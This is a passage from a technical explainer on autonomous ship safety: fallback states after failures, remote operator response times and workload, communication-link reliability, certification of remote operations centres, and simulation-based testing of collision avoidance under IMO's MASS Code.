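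The triggers also differ between sources. In the first part of EMSA's SAFEMASS study, a ship moves from a normal state to an abnormal one, and may then enter a minimum risk condition. The abnormal state roughly corresponds to the Code's degraded state. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association uses "fallback" for measures taken when an automated system malfunctions or leaves its own design domain. A single failed radar could therefore trigger a fallback under the Japanese procedure but only a degraded state under the Code. A shipyard that combines equipment from several suppliers needs to check what each supplier means by "fallback".

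The American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) call for a risk assessment showing that a failure won't make the ship uncontrollable, and an operator must be able to regain control at all times. The classification society uses these rules instead of a "minimum risk condition", which is not among the document's definitions. If a control station on shore loses power, its backup supply must last until the autonomous function has ended safely and the operator has taken control.

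These rules work best when somebody is available to take over. ABS considers fully autonomous, unmanned ships case by case. Such a ship needs a way to keep lookout as well as remain controllable, because it can hit something it doesn't detect even when its steering works perfectly.

### Losing propulsion in two places

The right response to a stopped engine depends on how much time the ship has before it reaches a hazard, which is the distance to the hazard divided by the ship's speed towards it.

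Suppose a ship is moving at 12 knots when its engine stops, with a bridge pier 0.6 nautical miles ahead. At a constant speed it would reach the pier in 0.6/12 hours, or three minutes. In fact it slows down, but not by much. The water's drag is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so a coasting ship's speed after a distance x is

v = v₀ exp(−x/L),

where v₀ is its starting speed and L is a length that depends on its mass and shape. *Dali* slowed from 8.9 to 7.2 knots over 775 metres, which gives an L of about 3,700 metres if drag alone slowed it. A ship with the same L would hit the pier after three and a half minutes, still moving at nearly 9 knots. Coasting gains it only half a minute.

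Drifting is no use here, and an anchor is unlikely to stop a large ship at that speed. The rudder still works while the ship is moving, although less well without the flow from the propeller. The best fallback is probably to steer towards open water or soft mud that the designers have chosen in advance, and to anchor once the ship has slowed. If the channel has no such place, the ship has no acceptable fallback for this failure and should go through more slowly or with a tug attached.

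The ship might need 10 seconds to confirm that the engine has stopped, 30 to try restarting it and 80 to turn, which uses two of the three minutes. Waiting another minute for an operator's decision would leave no time. It should therefore start the turn while it tries to restart the engine, and tell the operator what it is doing instead of asking for permission. It should also warn the bridge and nearby ships automatically, as *Dali*'s pilot did by calling his dispatcher.

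Suppose the engine stops in open water and the ship drifts at 1.5 knots towards a shore 6 nautical miles away. It will reach the shore in four hours. Drifting is a reasonable first state because it allows time to restart the engine or send a tug. If the water becomes shallow enough to anchor 2 nautical miles offshore, the ship gets there after 2 hours 40 minutes. It should anchor as soon as it arrives, 1 hour 20 minutes before it would reach the shore, in case the anchor drags.

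A tug that makes 12 knots and needs half an hour to attach a line can arrive in time from up to 42 miles away. If the operator waits an hour before calling it, the limit falls to 30 miles. The ship should keep recalculating the time it has left because its drift speed can change. At 3 knots, it would have only two hours.

| What needs power | Pier 0.6 miles ahead | Shore 6 miles away |
|---|---|---|
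| Steering | Immediately, for about 10 minutes | Only if the engine restarts |
| Position, radar, lights and radio | Immediately, then until a tug arrives | Until a tug arrives |
| Anchor release | Within minutes | After 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Engine restart | Immediately, but it may be too late to help | For repeated attempts over several hours |

If steering takes 60 kilowatts and the equipment in the second row takes 8, the ship near the pier needs 68 kilowatts at once. Over 10 minutes of steering and a 6-hour wait for a tug, it uses 58 kilowatt-hours. The ship offshore needs only 8 kilowatts but uses 192 kilowatt-hours if it has to wait 24 hours at anchor. These loads are invented and leave out the anchor and the engine restart. A battery chosen for one case could fail in the other, because the ship near the pier needs more power and the ship offshore needs more energy. The anchor release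 offshore also has to work after the battery has been draining for nearly three hours, so a test with a full battery would not be enough.

### Two fallbacks on one battery

A ship can have two fallback states that both depend on the same part, which makes them more likely to fail together. Suppose that steering to a refuge and dropping the anchor each fail once in 100 attempts, and that half of those failures come from the battery. Both would fail about once in 10,000 attempts if they had separate batteries, but about once in 200 if they shared one.

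A second battery is the simplest remedy, if it doesn't share a charger or switchboard whose failure would disable both. The designer could also make the anchor drop automatically when the power fails, but this could be dangerous at full speed or above a gas pipeline. A small, separate energy store that releases the anchor only on command would be safer.

Fallback states may share systems other than batteries. For example, holding position and going to a refuge may both rely on satellite positioning. Designers can find such overlaps by extending RBAT's list of the systems that each action depends on to cover the fallback states. The list should also include the cause of the original failure, because a fire that stops the engine may also burn through the anchor's control cable.

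### Triggers that come too late or too often

The trigger for entering a fallback state should depend on the time the ship needs to reach that state, plus a margin. Designers often use a fixed value instead, such as 20 percent of battery charge. On a ship that uses 1 percent a minute, this leaves 20 minutes. That is plenty if the refuge is 10 minutes away, but if it is 45 minutes away, the ship will run out of power 25 minutes short of it.

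The same applies to fog. If the last anchorage is at the entrance to a channel, the ship has to assess there whether visibility will stay good enough for the whole passage. Under the Code's chapter on alerts, the ship should warn its operators both when a critical system is about to leave its design domain and when it has left. Designers can use the first warning to start the response before the system leaves its domain.

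Triggering a fallback too early also adds risk, because every unnecessary stop exposes the ship to the dangers of being stopped. A poorly chosen trigger can also make the ship switch back and forth between modes. For example, a ship might slow from 12 to 5 knots whenever visibility falls below 1 mile and speed up again when it rises above 1 mile. In patchy fog, it could change speed several times an hour, which would make it hard for other ships to predict and give the operator another alert each time.

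Engineers usually solve this by making it harder to leave a fallback state than to enter it. For example, the ship could slow down when visibility drops to 1 mile but speed up only after it has stayed above 1.5 miles for 20 minutes. Under the Code, designers should define the conditions for recovery in advance, so these values belong in the fallback response.

### When many ships stop together

A power cut at a remote operations centre, a software fault or satellite interference could put many ships into a fallback state at the same time. Each ship's risk assessment may be sound for that ship alone but not cover this situation, because it is based on the anchorage having space and a tug being free. If one tug needs two hours for each ship and five ships need help, the last ship waits eight hours, twice as long as the drifting ship had.

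Øie and colleagues suggest an emergency button ashore that puts the whole fleet into a minimum risk condition. This would be useful after a cyberattack or the discovery of a dangerous software fault. The button should put each ship into the state that suits its location, rather than stopping them all. A ship in open water might slow down while one in a harbour channel continues to the nearest berth.

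The IMO classifies abnormal situations that involve more than one autonomous ship as alarms. It also requires that neither the failure of a remote operations centre nor its later recovery create an intolerable risk on or around the ships. Recovery needs planning because ships that stopped together could all start moving at once when the link returns. Operators should restart them one at a time, beginning with those closest to a hazard, and the others need enough power to wait until they are restarted.

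## Relying on a supervisor ashore

The earlier calculation of 2,000 encounters a year assumed that a remote operator catches nine out of ten failures of the navigation system. If the operator misses more than one in four, navigation failures alone account for all the collisions the ship's target allows. The operator can catch enough failures only if the ship gives enough warning, no other ship needs attention at that moment and the link is working.

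### From the alert to the turn

An intervention has six steps. The ship sends an alert, and the operator notices it, works out what is happening, decides what to do and sends a command. Then the ship has to respond.

The best figures give the total time for the human steps in a takeover. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners how long they take to reach the bridge and understand the situation when a junior officer calls them in an emergency. The average answer was 2.9 minutes and the longest was 10 minutes.

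The table divides these two totals into steps. The division and the times for the alert and the command are invented. The 80 seconds for turning clear come from the earlier kayak example.

| Step | Operator already watching this ship | Master called from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ship detects a problem and sends an alert | 5 s | 5 s |
| Person notices and reaches the controls | 3 s | 60 s |
| Person understands the situation | 12 s | 90 s |
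| Person decides | 5 s | 25 s |
| Command reaches the ship | 1 s | 1 s |
| Ship turns clear | 80 s | 80 s |
| Total | 106 s | 261 s |
| Distance covered at 12 knots | 650 m | 1,610 m |

In the kayak example, software acting alone had to detect the kayak at least 620 metres ahead. If the software detects it at that distance and then calls an operator, even one who is already watching will act about 30 metres too late. Both people would have plenty of time to deal with the coaster, which was 20 minutes away. The designer can therefore count an operator as a mitigation layer only for failures that leave enough time for both the operator and the ship to respond.

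The survey relies on memory. Its figure of three minutes is probably too pessimistic for a remote operator at a desk, who doesn't have to climb from a cabin to a bridge, but it is more realistic for one who has left the room. In their most stressful calls, the masters needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes before it was too late, so officers on conventional ships typically call with more than twice the necessary time left. A navigation system that alerted the operator with 30 seconds left would give much less warning than these officers do.

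### One operator, several ships

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested supervision in a simulator with 32 participants, including navigators and gamers. The participants watched one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then had to take control in two critical events. The automation detected the first event and handed over control, but participants had to detect the second themselves. They had either 20 or 60 seconds to act, and some had a decision support system.

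People performed worse when they supervised three vessels, when they had less time and when they had no decision support. Longer monitoring made them more bored but had only minor effects on how well they intervened. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall.

The finding about boredom is only mildly reassuring, because half an hour is short compared with a watch of several hours. The result for gamers doesn't show that they could do the job, since a one-minute intervention tests little of what an officer learns. The experiment's evidence is strongest for the direction of each effect. Its 64 interventions are too few to establish, for example, that operators miss only one event in 100.

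Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration in which one operator supervised several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions. The Norwegian project that includes *Yara Birkeland* nevertheless already has approval for two vessels per operator, and the designers of MUNIN envisaged six.

The more ships an operator supervises, the more likely the operator is to be busy when one of them needs help. For a rough calculation, suppose each ship needs the operator's full attention 5 percent of the time, or 72 minutes a day. With two ships, when one needs help, there is a 5 percent chance that the operator is busy with the other. This rises to about 10 percent with three ships and about 23 percent with six. The real figures will be higher for ships on the same route, because they meet the same fog and tend to need help at the same time.

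Under IMO's MASS Code, a change such as adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original approval. This is sensible because an operator with one ship is never busy with another. But going from two ships to three matters just as much in this calculation, so an Administration should ask for a new workload estimate whenever ships are added.

Emergencies set a stricter limit on how many ships one person can supervise. Each ship has one master at a time, who may work ashore if nobody is on board but should otherwise be on the ship. The Code doesn't limit how many ships one person may be master of. But when an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. During that time, a master of three ships can't look after the other two. The centre would have to transfer command of them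 to somebody else, who needs time to become familiar with each ship before accepting responsibility.

### How much of the target the operator can carry

Even after an alert, an operator can fail to prevent a collision because there is too little time, because the response is wrong or because the link is down. Suppose that 5 percent of navigation failures leave too little time, the operator mishandles 4 percent of the rest, and the link is absent for 0.1 percent of them. The chance of missing a failure is

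1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.999) = 0.089,

or about 1 in 11, slightly better than the 1 in 10 assumed earlier.

Veitch and colleagues' results suggest that the same operator will perform worse when supervising three ships, though the size of the drop used here is invented. If 15 percent of failures now leave too little time and the operator mishandles 10 percent of the rest, the chance of a miss rises to 24 percent. That is just under the limit of one in four and leaves almost none of the target for steering or power failures. If earlier alerts reduce the share of failures that leave too little time to 5 percent, the chance of a miss falls to 15 percent with no change in staff.

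This all assumes that the ship raises an alert. If one navigation failure in five is silent and a passive supervisor catches none of those, the total for an operator with a single ship rises from 9 to 27 percent, which is over the limit. Faster operators wouldn't help with silent failures. Catching them requires an independent detector or active supervision, as with the misread kayak.

Another way to gain time is to have the ship do something cautious while it waits. Christensen and colleagues built a system called Semantic Lookout that does this. It marks several short, pre-checked paths on a camera image, and a vision-language model (a program trained on pictures and text together) selects one or keeps the vessel where it is. The system is meant for scenes where the ship must recognize what something means, such as a flag that marks divers in the water. Ordinary collision-avoidance software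 would ignore the flag.

The team evaluated the system on 40 harbour scenes. Models with response times under 10 seconds did nearly as well at scene understanding as slower ones, and the system kept farther from fires than simple rules based only on geometry did. The team also ran the whole sequence of alert, cautious manoeuvre and joystick takeover on the water. A 10-second response is fast enough to be useful if the operator needs 20 seconds or more to respond. But these tests used one small vessel that relied on cameras alone, so they don't show that an operator with such a system could safely supervise three ships.

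### Alerts that replace a briefing

When a master comes to the bridge, the officer on watch can explain what is wrong, but the remote operator of a ship with no crew aboard has only its alarms and messages. For their most stressful calls, the masters rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 cases and the bridge's alarms and messages as effective in only 18.

The Code's chapter on alerts addresses Øie and colleagues' worry about too many alarms, which applies here too. Where practicable, a situation should produce no more than one alert, and the system should keep the number of high-priority alerts low. A workstation that displays alerts from several ships should sort them by ship, and the operator should be able to pass one ship's alerts to a colleague at another workstation.

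An alert should also help the operator understand the consequences and choose an action. "Unidentified object 900 metres ahead, last safe turn in 65 seconds" does this better than "Low classification confidence", which describes only a problem in the software. If the ship is travelling at 12 knots and needs 80 seconds for the turn, the operator has about 65 seconds left to start it.

Designers also need to find out which alerts matter. When the masters listed the usual reasons for calling them, none mentioned fire, yet fire was among the most stressful calls. A team that asks seafarers only about routine problems could easily miss the rare ones.

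### HMNZS *Manawanui*: who is steering?

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy's HMNZS *Manawanui* was surveying a reef off the south coast of Upolu in Samoa. The crew tried to turn the ship away from land, but it kept its heading. The navy's court of inquiry found that the autopilot was still engaged and was holding the ship on course towards the reef, while the crew believed that the thruster controls had failed. The ship ran aground, caught fire and sank the next day. All 75 people on board survived.

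The thrusters were working, and the autopilot was doing what it was designed to do. Another officer was supervising the officer at the controls, and the commanding officer was also on the bridge. A supervisor who shares the operator's mistaken belief about the ship adds very little protection, which makes it hard to count a supervisor as an independent layer.

Under chapter 18 of the Code, which covers transfers of control between ship and shore, only one location should be able to control the ship at a time. Both the ship and the centre should clearly show which location has control, and the ship should never be without control during a transfer.

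These rules deal well with confusion about which station has control. *Manawanui*'s crew were at the right station but did not realise the autopilot was on. The requirement for an autonomous ship should therefore also cover who or what is steering, and the display should show this right next to the controls. Moving the joystick should either take control from the autopilot or immediately produce a message that the autopilot still has it. Christensen and colleagues chose the first option and gave the joystick priority over the software. Its drawback is that somebody can take control by accidentally knocking the joystick, so the designer might require a firm movement that lasts half a second.

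Chapter 16 calls for an override that works immediately, and chapter 8 calls for operators to have "ample time" to understand the situation before they assume control. To satisfy both, the ship should alert operators early enough that nobody has to use the override before understanding what it will do.

### A link that is available 99.9 percent of the time

A link that is available 99.9 percent of the time is absent for

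0.001 × 8,760 = 8.76 hours a year.

One outage of almost nine hours gives this figure, and so do 526 outages of one minute. To handle the long outage, the ship needs a fallback state that it can maintain for nine hours. The short outages would happen about ten times a week, so a ship that entered a fallback state every time would be a nuisance to other traffic. But each one lasts three times as long as a 20-second takeover, so the ship can't ignore them near a hazard. A requirement for the link should therefore specify the longest acceptable outage and the number of outages, as well as the percentage.

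A second link, like a second radar or engine, helps far less if even a small proportion of outages affect both.

| Links, each available 99.9% of the time | Time per year with no link |
|---|---|
| One | 8.8 hours |
| Two, all outages independent | 32 seconds |
| Two, 5% of each link's outages shared | 27 minutes |

Two satellite services from different companies can fail together if they use antennas on the same mast, draw power from the same switchboard or enter the centre through the same cable. Heavy rain or jamming can also affect both. A satellite link and a mobile phone network have less in common, but phone coverage ends a short distance from the coast.

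The yearly average can also understate how often the link is down when the ship needs it. If the navigation system fails twice a year and link outages are unrelated, a failure will coincide with an outage about once in 500 years. But if one in ten of those failures comes from a blackout that also shuts down the antennas, the operator is cut off in 10 percent of failures, or about once in five years. That is a hundred times the average figure. Giving the antennas and modem their own battery may help more than buying a second satellite subscription.

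Chapter 17 calls for the link to stay "at capacity" after a single failure. A backup that carries only text messages wouldn't meet this if the operator normally relies on video. The Code also calls for a list of what to send first when capacity falls, so that, for instance, commands and alarms get through before camera images. The list is a sensible precaution against a second failure or a congested network, but it doesn't replace the backup. An operator with alarms but no pictures will take longer to understand what is happening, which was already the longest of the human steps.

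Satellite links also add delay. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a camera image takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the ground, and the operator's response takes as long to return. At 12 knots, the ship moves 3 metres in that half-second. The delay hardly matters when the operator is avoiding a ship a mile away, but it can make them overcorrect when bringing a ship alongside a quay. The Code calls for separate connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage, so the designer can set a stricter limit on delay in harbour.

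### "Always prepared", even when the link is down

Under clause 8.7.2, crew members and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions. But chapter 17 is written on the assumption that the link will sometimes fail, in which case the ship should enter a fallback state if necessary. If nobody is on board, clause 8.7.2 cannot be met literally, because no one can take over while the link is down. A single link with 99.9 percent availability is down for almost nine hours a year.

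It is more workable to read "prepared" as covering what the company controls at the centre, such as staffing, training and screens, and to require the ship to cope on its own while the link is down. The fallback states then cover the failures that the designers foresaw, and the operator deals with the rest.

An applicant might excuse a poor fallback because an operator is always ready, or an overloaded operator because the ship has a fallback. An Administration can guard against this by asking for two risk calculations and requiring an acceptable result from both. The first should assume that the operator cannot help during the longest link outage the ship might face. The second should assume that the link works but the ship meets a situation for which it has no suitable fallback state.

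Schipper and Hijdra (2025) of the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN studied remotely controlled inland shipping for Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that manages the country's main waterways. In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, they treat a total loss of the data connection as a critical concern unless someone proves otherwise. They want a competent operator to remain in the wheelhouse until the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

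This conclusion is right for a vessel that somebody steers directly from land, because losing the link leaves nobody steering, often close to a river bank. It applies less strictly to a ship at sea that normally navigates itself, since that ship may already have the kind of fallback Schipper and Hijdra ask for. They also assumed that the operators were not tired, ill or distracted, so such problems at a real centre could only strengthen the case for caution.

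### Rested people, missing cues

The best argument for moving the watch ashore is that operators can sleep better. The officer on *Hafnia Nile* was badly short of sleep. An operator who lives near the centre can sleep at home, away from the ship's motion. The centre can also replace somebody who falls ill. Øie and colleagues suggest keeping an off-duty operator on call, and training the engine operator to supervise navigation if the bridge operator is busy or absent. Night shifts still tire people on land, so the benefit depends on the company not using its easier access to staff to justify longer hours.

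A ship's crew can include only a few engineers, but a centre ashore can also employ a specialist in one type of engine to support 20 ships. A specialist who saw the same fault on another ship last month may diagnose it faster than an engineer on board who is seeing it for the first time, although the repair may still have to wait until the ship reaches port.

An operator ashore cannot feel or smell what is happening on the ship. People on board feel a change in vibration, notice that the ship is rolling more slowly than usual or smell smoke. In a University of Southampton doctoral thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch argues that without these cues remote operators depend more on technology and find decisions harder. Sensors can replace some of the cues. The Code calls for a system that continuously assesses the ship's stability, and microphones and vibration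 sensors are cheap. But sensors detect only what somebody thought to measure, so they can miss a problem that a person on board may notice before knowing what it is.

Operators' skill is harder to preserve, because the better the automation, the less often they steer a ship themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, which they rarely practise. The Code calls for remote operators to be at least as qualified as seafarers and to have extra training in remote operation. However, when an Administration renews an officer's certificate, it may accept experience at a remote operations centre in place of time at sea, so an officer could keep a certificate for years while mostly watching screens. Regular simulator sessions with manual steering, silent failures and lost links seem a reasonable condition for accepting that experience.

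### Certifying a centre without starting again

A remote operations centre with 20 ships holds 20 certificates, one for each ship. The record attached to each certificate includes the centre's operating restrictions and the link performance that the Administration has accepted. Surveyors check the ship and the centre together, because each can work well alone and still be incompatible with the other. If the centre loses a certificate, the Administration should also review that ship's own certificate.

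Each ship has a document that sets the minimum number of people at the centre ashore. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for its watches, which every Administration that issued one of those documents has to approve. If a centre's 20 ships fly five flags, five governments have to agree on how it shares its operators among them. A specialist company can run the centre under its own safety management system, as long as the ship's certificates and procedures make clear who is responsible for what.

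Much of this work will be repetitive. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center propose a database of hazards, so that a new applicant could begin with those that others have already analysed. They start with a general diagram of the functions that a centre and a ship perform together, derive categories of technical and human hazard sources from it, and examine which analysis methods could fill each category. The proposal is still a concept, and their assessment of the methods is preliminary.

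There is a gap to fill, because one review that Neurohr and colleagues cite found that, among the studies it evaluated, STPA was the only method analysts had applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and centre. Reusing database entries should work best for hazards that are the same for every ship, such as a power cut at the centre or a frozen workstation. It will work less well for hazards that depend on the pairing of ship and centre. An operator who needs 60 seconds to respond may be quick enough for a ship in open water but far too slow for a ferry in a harbour, even when using the same workstation. If a database entry is wrong, the mistake will pass into every approval that relies on it, so each certificate should record which entries it used.

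## Showing that the requirement is met, before and during service

The designers of an autonomous ship can calculate that it will have fewer than one serious collision in 1,000 ship-years, but the Administration still has to decide whether to believe them. It would take far too long to check the calculation by sailing the ship and counting its collisions.

### Three thousand years without a collision

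If collisions happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in T ship-years is exp(−λT). A dangerous ship would be unlikely to sail for long without a collision, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies exp(−λT) = 0.05, which gives

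λ ≈ 3/T.

Showing that the collision rate is below 0.001 per ship per year takes 3,000 ship-years of operation without a collision. Twenty ships would need 150 years to accumulate that much. If they had one collision in that time, they would need about 4,700 ship-years in total. A six-month trial of one ship without a collision rules out only rates above six collisions a year.

Even a ship whose true collision rate is half the target has only a 22 percent chance of passing this test, which requires 3,000 ship-years without a collision. Those ship-years can also be added together only if the software stays the same, because any update could change the rate.

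### What near misses and component tests can add

Near misses happen more often than collisions, so their rate takes less time to measure. Suppose conventional ships have 500 near misses for every serious collision (an invented ratio). A target of 0.001 collisions a year then corresponds to 0.5 near misses a year, and six ship-years without a near miss would be enough to show that the rate is no higher.

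This works only if the ratio of near misses to collisions is the same for autonomous ships, and it may not be. Software might keep well clear of every vessel it detects but hit the few it fails to detect. With 50 near misses per collision instead of 500, the same clean record would be consistent with 0.01 collisions a year, ten times the target. Several near misses in a month are therefore a good reason to stop a trial, but having none is a weak reason to approve the ship.

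Component tests rely on a different assumption, that operators catch real failures as often as staged ones. In the earlier calculation of 2,000 encounters a year, the navigation system was allowed to fail in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the remote operator to miss 1 failure in 10. Showing the first figure takes 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 18 months of sailing by one ship. To show the second, operators must catch about 30 staged failures in a row, which takes a few days in a simulator. Multiplying the two results gives a failure rate too low to measure directly, but that rate is wrong if the same dirty lens misleads both the software and the operators.

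Hardware tests have a similar limit. If ten pumps each run for 1,000 hours without failing, their mean time between failures is at least 3,300 hours, at the same level of confidence. This figure holds only if the failure rate is constant, so it doesn't account for a seal that wears out after 4,000 hours.

DNV argues in *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* that real-life testing alone can't provide enough assurance for highly automated ships. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, though DNV runs a simulation platform and so has an interest in it.

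### The plan comes before the tests

Under IMO's approval process, the applicant submits a verification and validation plan at the end of preliminary design approval. Verification checks that a system meets its technical requirements, and validation checks that the ship is effective and safe in real operation. For example, a camera system that detects kayaks at the required 620 metres passes verification, but it fails validation if the ship turns so slowly that it needs 700 metres to avoid them.

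The test plan should cover the functions with the highest risk, each system's operating limits, and the fallback states. It should also cover wrong or unexpected inputs, including their order and timing, and how the systems react to faults. The tests themselves should not create new hazards.

Writing the plan before testing makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the results. A team that has already seen 990 successes in 1,000 tests can find a reason why 990 is enough. The Administration should therefore approve the pass mark, the number of tests and the grounds for discarding a test before testing starts. The Code allows changes to the plan after that point. A change is sensible if a test reveals an unforeseen hazard, but not if it only lowers the pass mark.

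### Simulating thousands of encounters

IMO recommends simulations or model tests before the full-scale test. Testers connect the ship's navigation software to a simulated ship, sea and traffic, and watch what the software does. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that generates encounters and checks compliance with COLREG automatically.

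Testers first have to choose which encounters with other vessels to test. Recorded AIS traffic has realistic routes and speeds, but it leaves out most kayaks, and the recorded ships can't react when the autonomous ship does something new. Computer-generated encounters fill these gaps, but testers then have to estimate how often each would occur at sea. Testers can also vary the autonomous ship's own route. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) concerns a search for routes that make a vessel's software adapt its behaviour.

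Next, the testers need a score for each run. Pedersen and colleagues wanted it to cover safety, compliance with COLREG and possibly the efficiency of the voyage. If the score left out efficiency, a ship could earn a perfect score by stopping whenever it detects another vessel.

The number of possible encounters soon becomes unmanageable. If six quantities, such as the other ship's speed and bearing, can each take ten values, there are a million combinations. At one minute per simulation, a single computer would need almost two years to simulate them all.

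### A method that looks for the worst cases

*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben et al., 2022) combines a precise way of scoring each simulation run with a statistical model that helps choose the next one, to make the search more efficient.

They wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. A computer can check such a rule and calculate a robustness score, which measures how comfortably the ship met it or how badly it broke it. The rules and results in this table are invented:

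| Rule | Result of the run | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay at least 500 m from the other ship | Closest distance 620 m | +120 m |
| Always stay at least 500 m from the other ship | Closest distance 430 m | −70 m |
| Turn at least 30° to starboard within 5 minutes | Largest turn in that time 34° | +4° |

The robustness score for an "always" rule comes from the worst moment of the run, and the score for a "within 5 minutes" rule comes from the best moment in that period. A pass or fail result would treat distances of 510 and 900 metres alike, whereas the robustness score shows when a small change might cause a failure. Combining rules requires someone to choose a scale for each, because 4 degrees and 120 metres aren't directly comparable.

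The statistical model is a Gaussian process. It uses the runs so far to estimate the score of every untested encounter, with more uncertainty for encounters less like the tested ones. The model updates its estimates after each run, and they help determine the next test.

For example, the model might predict a margin of 200 metres for one encounter, with a standard deviation of 30 metres, and 150 metres for another, with a standard deviation of 120 metres. Two standard deviations below the estimate, the margin is 140 metres for the first encounter and −90 metres for the second, so the second is the better one to simulate. Testers could stop once this lower estimate is above zero for every encounter in the range, and report that they have covered the range.

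The model usually predicts similar scores for similar encounters, which is a weakness near COLREG's sharp boundaries, such as the one between crossing and overtaking at 22.5 degrees behind the beam. The software may turn the ship one way at 22 degrees and the other way at 23, so the model could easily miss a failure between two good results. Testers should add runs on both sides of each boundary.

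To estimate how often the ship will fail at sea, testers need a random sample of simulated encounters, separate from the coverage tests, in which each kind of encounter is as common as in real traffic. If 3,000 such runs produce no failures, they support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 encounters, provided that the simulator is accurate. A search that deliberately looks for trouble may find 40 failures in 1,000 runs, but this doesn't mean that the ship fails in 4 percent of encounters at sea, because the search favors difficult encounters.

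DNV's researchers have continued this work. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023) expected simulation to play an important role in documenting that collision and grounding avoidance systems are safe and comply with COLREG. In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) adopted the same logic as Torben's team. A shared formal language would let an Administration compare two suppliers' systems under identical rules, although people would still have to agree on the distances and times in those rules.

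### Checking the simulator against the sea

Thousands of simulated runs can give a precise but wrong result, so testers should repeat some of the manoeuvres with the real ship and measure the difference. If the simulated ship takes 80 seconds to turn clear of a kayak and the real one takes 95, the real ship travels about 90 metres farther at 12 knots. The required detection distance then rises from 620 to about 710 metres, and earlier tests passed at 620 metres no longer count.

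Testers can allow for the simulator's remaining error by raising the pass mark. If simulated passing distances are usually within 40 metres of measured ones, they can require a robustness of at least 40 metres instead of zero. They should also measure the error in difficult manoeuvres, since a simulator that is accurate in calm, deep water may be much less accurate in shallow water or a strong wind.

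Sensors are harder to simulate than ship movements, because an artificial image may lack whatever causes detection errors in a real one. One check is to film a real encounter, such as one with a kayak, recreate it in the simulator and compare the detector's results. If it detects the simulated kayak at 900 metres and the real one at 650, the simulated images are too easy.

Tests on a scale model can bridge simulation and sea trials. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a test tank with a matching simulator. Dietrich's team used the tank to check an autonomous docking system on a model vessel. In the simulator, Krasowski's team monitored whether a moving vessel followed a navigation rule written in signal temporal logic. Their monitor predicts where the vessel could go next and allows for errors in the mathematical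 model when it calculates the safety margin. A similar monitor could run on a ship in service and warn the operator before the ship breaks the rule.

A model test at a scale of 1 to 25 reproduces waves correctly only if events happen five times as fast as they would at sea. One second of computing time therefore affects the model as much as five seconds would affect the full-size ship, so software that is fast enough in the tank may be faster than necessary at sea.

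### Connecting the parts and breaking them

The Code's testing procedure also includes component tests, integration tests and system tests. Integration tests check for faults between parts that each work correctly alone. For example, radar software may report speed in metres per second to a planner that reads the number as knots. Another ship travelling at 12 knots would then appear to be travelling at about 6, and the planner would calculate twice as much time to avoid that ship as it really had.

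Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the ship responds. The plan should cover how systems react to failures and wrong inputs, and fault injection is the most direct way to test this, although Annex 1 of the Code doesn't use the term. A tester might unplug a radar, delay its messages by two seconds or freeze the ship's position on the chart. The frozen position can be the most dangerous of these faults because an old signal can look normal, while a missing one usually triggers an alarm.

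The *Dali* lost power a second time because its flushing pump didn't restart. A deliberate blackout could have revealed this problem, but only if the generators had been drawing fuel through that pump during the test. A shipyard would naturally test with the proper fuel pumps, and the ship could pass. Owners should therefore repeat important fault tests in service, with the machinery set up as people really use it.

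Nobody can test every combination of faults. With 200 possible faults and six situations, testing each fault alone takes 1,200 runs, while testing every pair takes 119,400. Testers therefore have to run most pairs in the simulator, and can save the real ship for pairs of faults that share something, such as a switchboard, a cable route or a piece of software.

### The provisional certificate and the trial at sea

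An Administration can issue provisional certificates to the ship and its remote operations centre before the full-scale test. By then the individual systems should have passed their tests, and the Administration should have accepted any simulation results and approved the updated design. During the trial, IMO calls for extra measures to reduce risk, such as operating the ship in a different mode from the final one. For example, a ship that will later sail without a bridge crew could keep one during the trial.

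This crew makes the trial safer but its results harder to interpret. Suppose the crew takes over 12 times in three months and the ship has no collisions. If the testers count only collisions, they credit the software with the crew's work, but counting every takeover as a failure would also count those where the crew was just being cautious. The testers can recreate the situation before each takeover in the simulator and let the software continue, to see whether it would have avoided the danger.

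Three months of sailing provide about 500 encounters at the rate used earlier. If the navigation system handles all of them, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 167, six times the limit of 1 in 1,000.

IMO nevertheless rightly states that simulation should not replace full-scale testing. A full-scale trial can reveal problems that nobody put in the simulator, such as spray that dries on a lens or a crane that blocks the satellite antenna. The Code also calls for remote operators to take part in validation in realistic situations. Because the trial is short and a month in empty water would provide very little evidence, most of the trial should be spent on difficult conditions such as dusk, rain and harbour approaches.

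### When drone boats failed their tests

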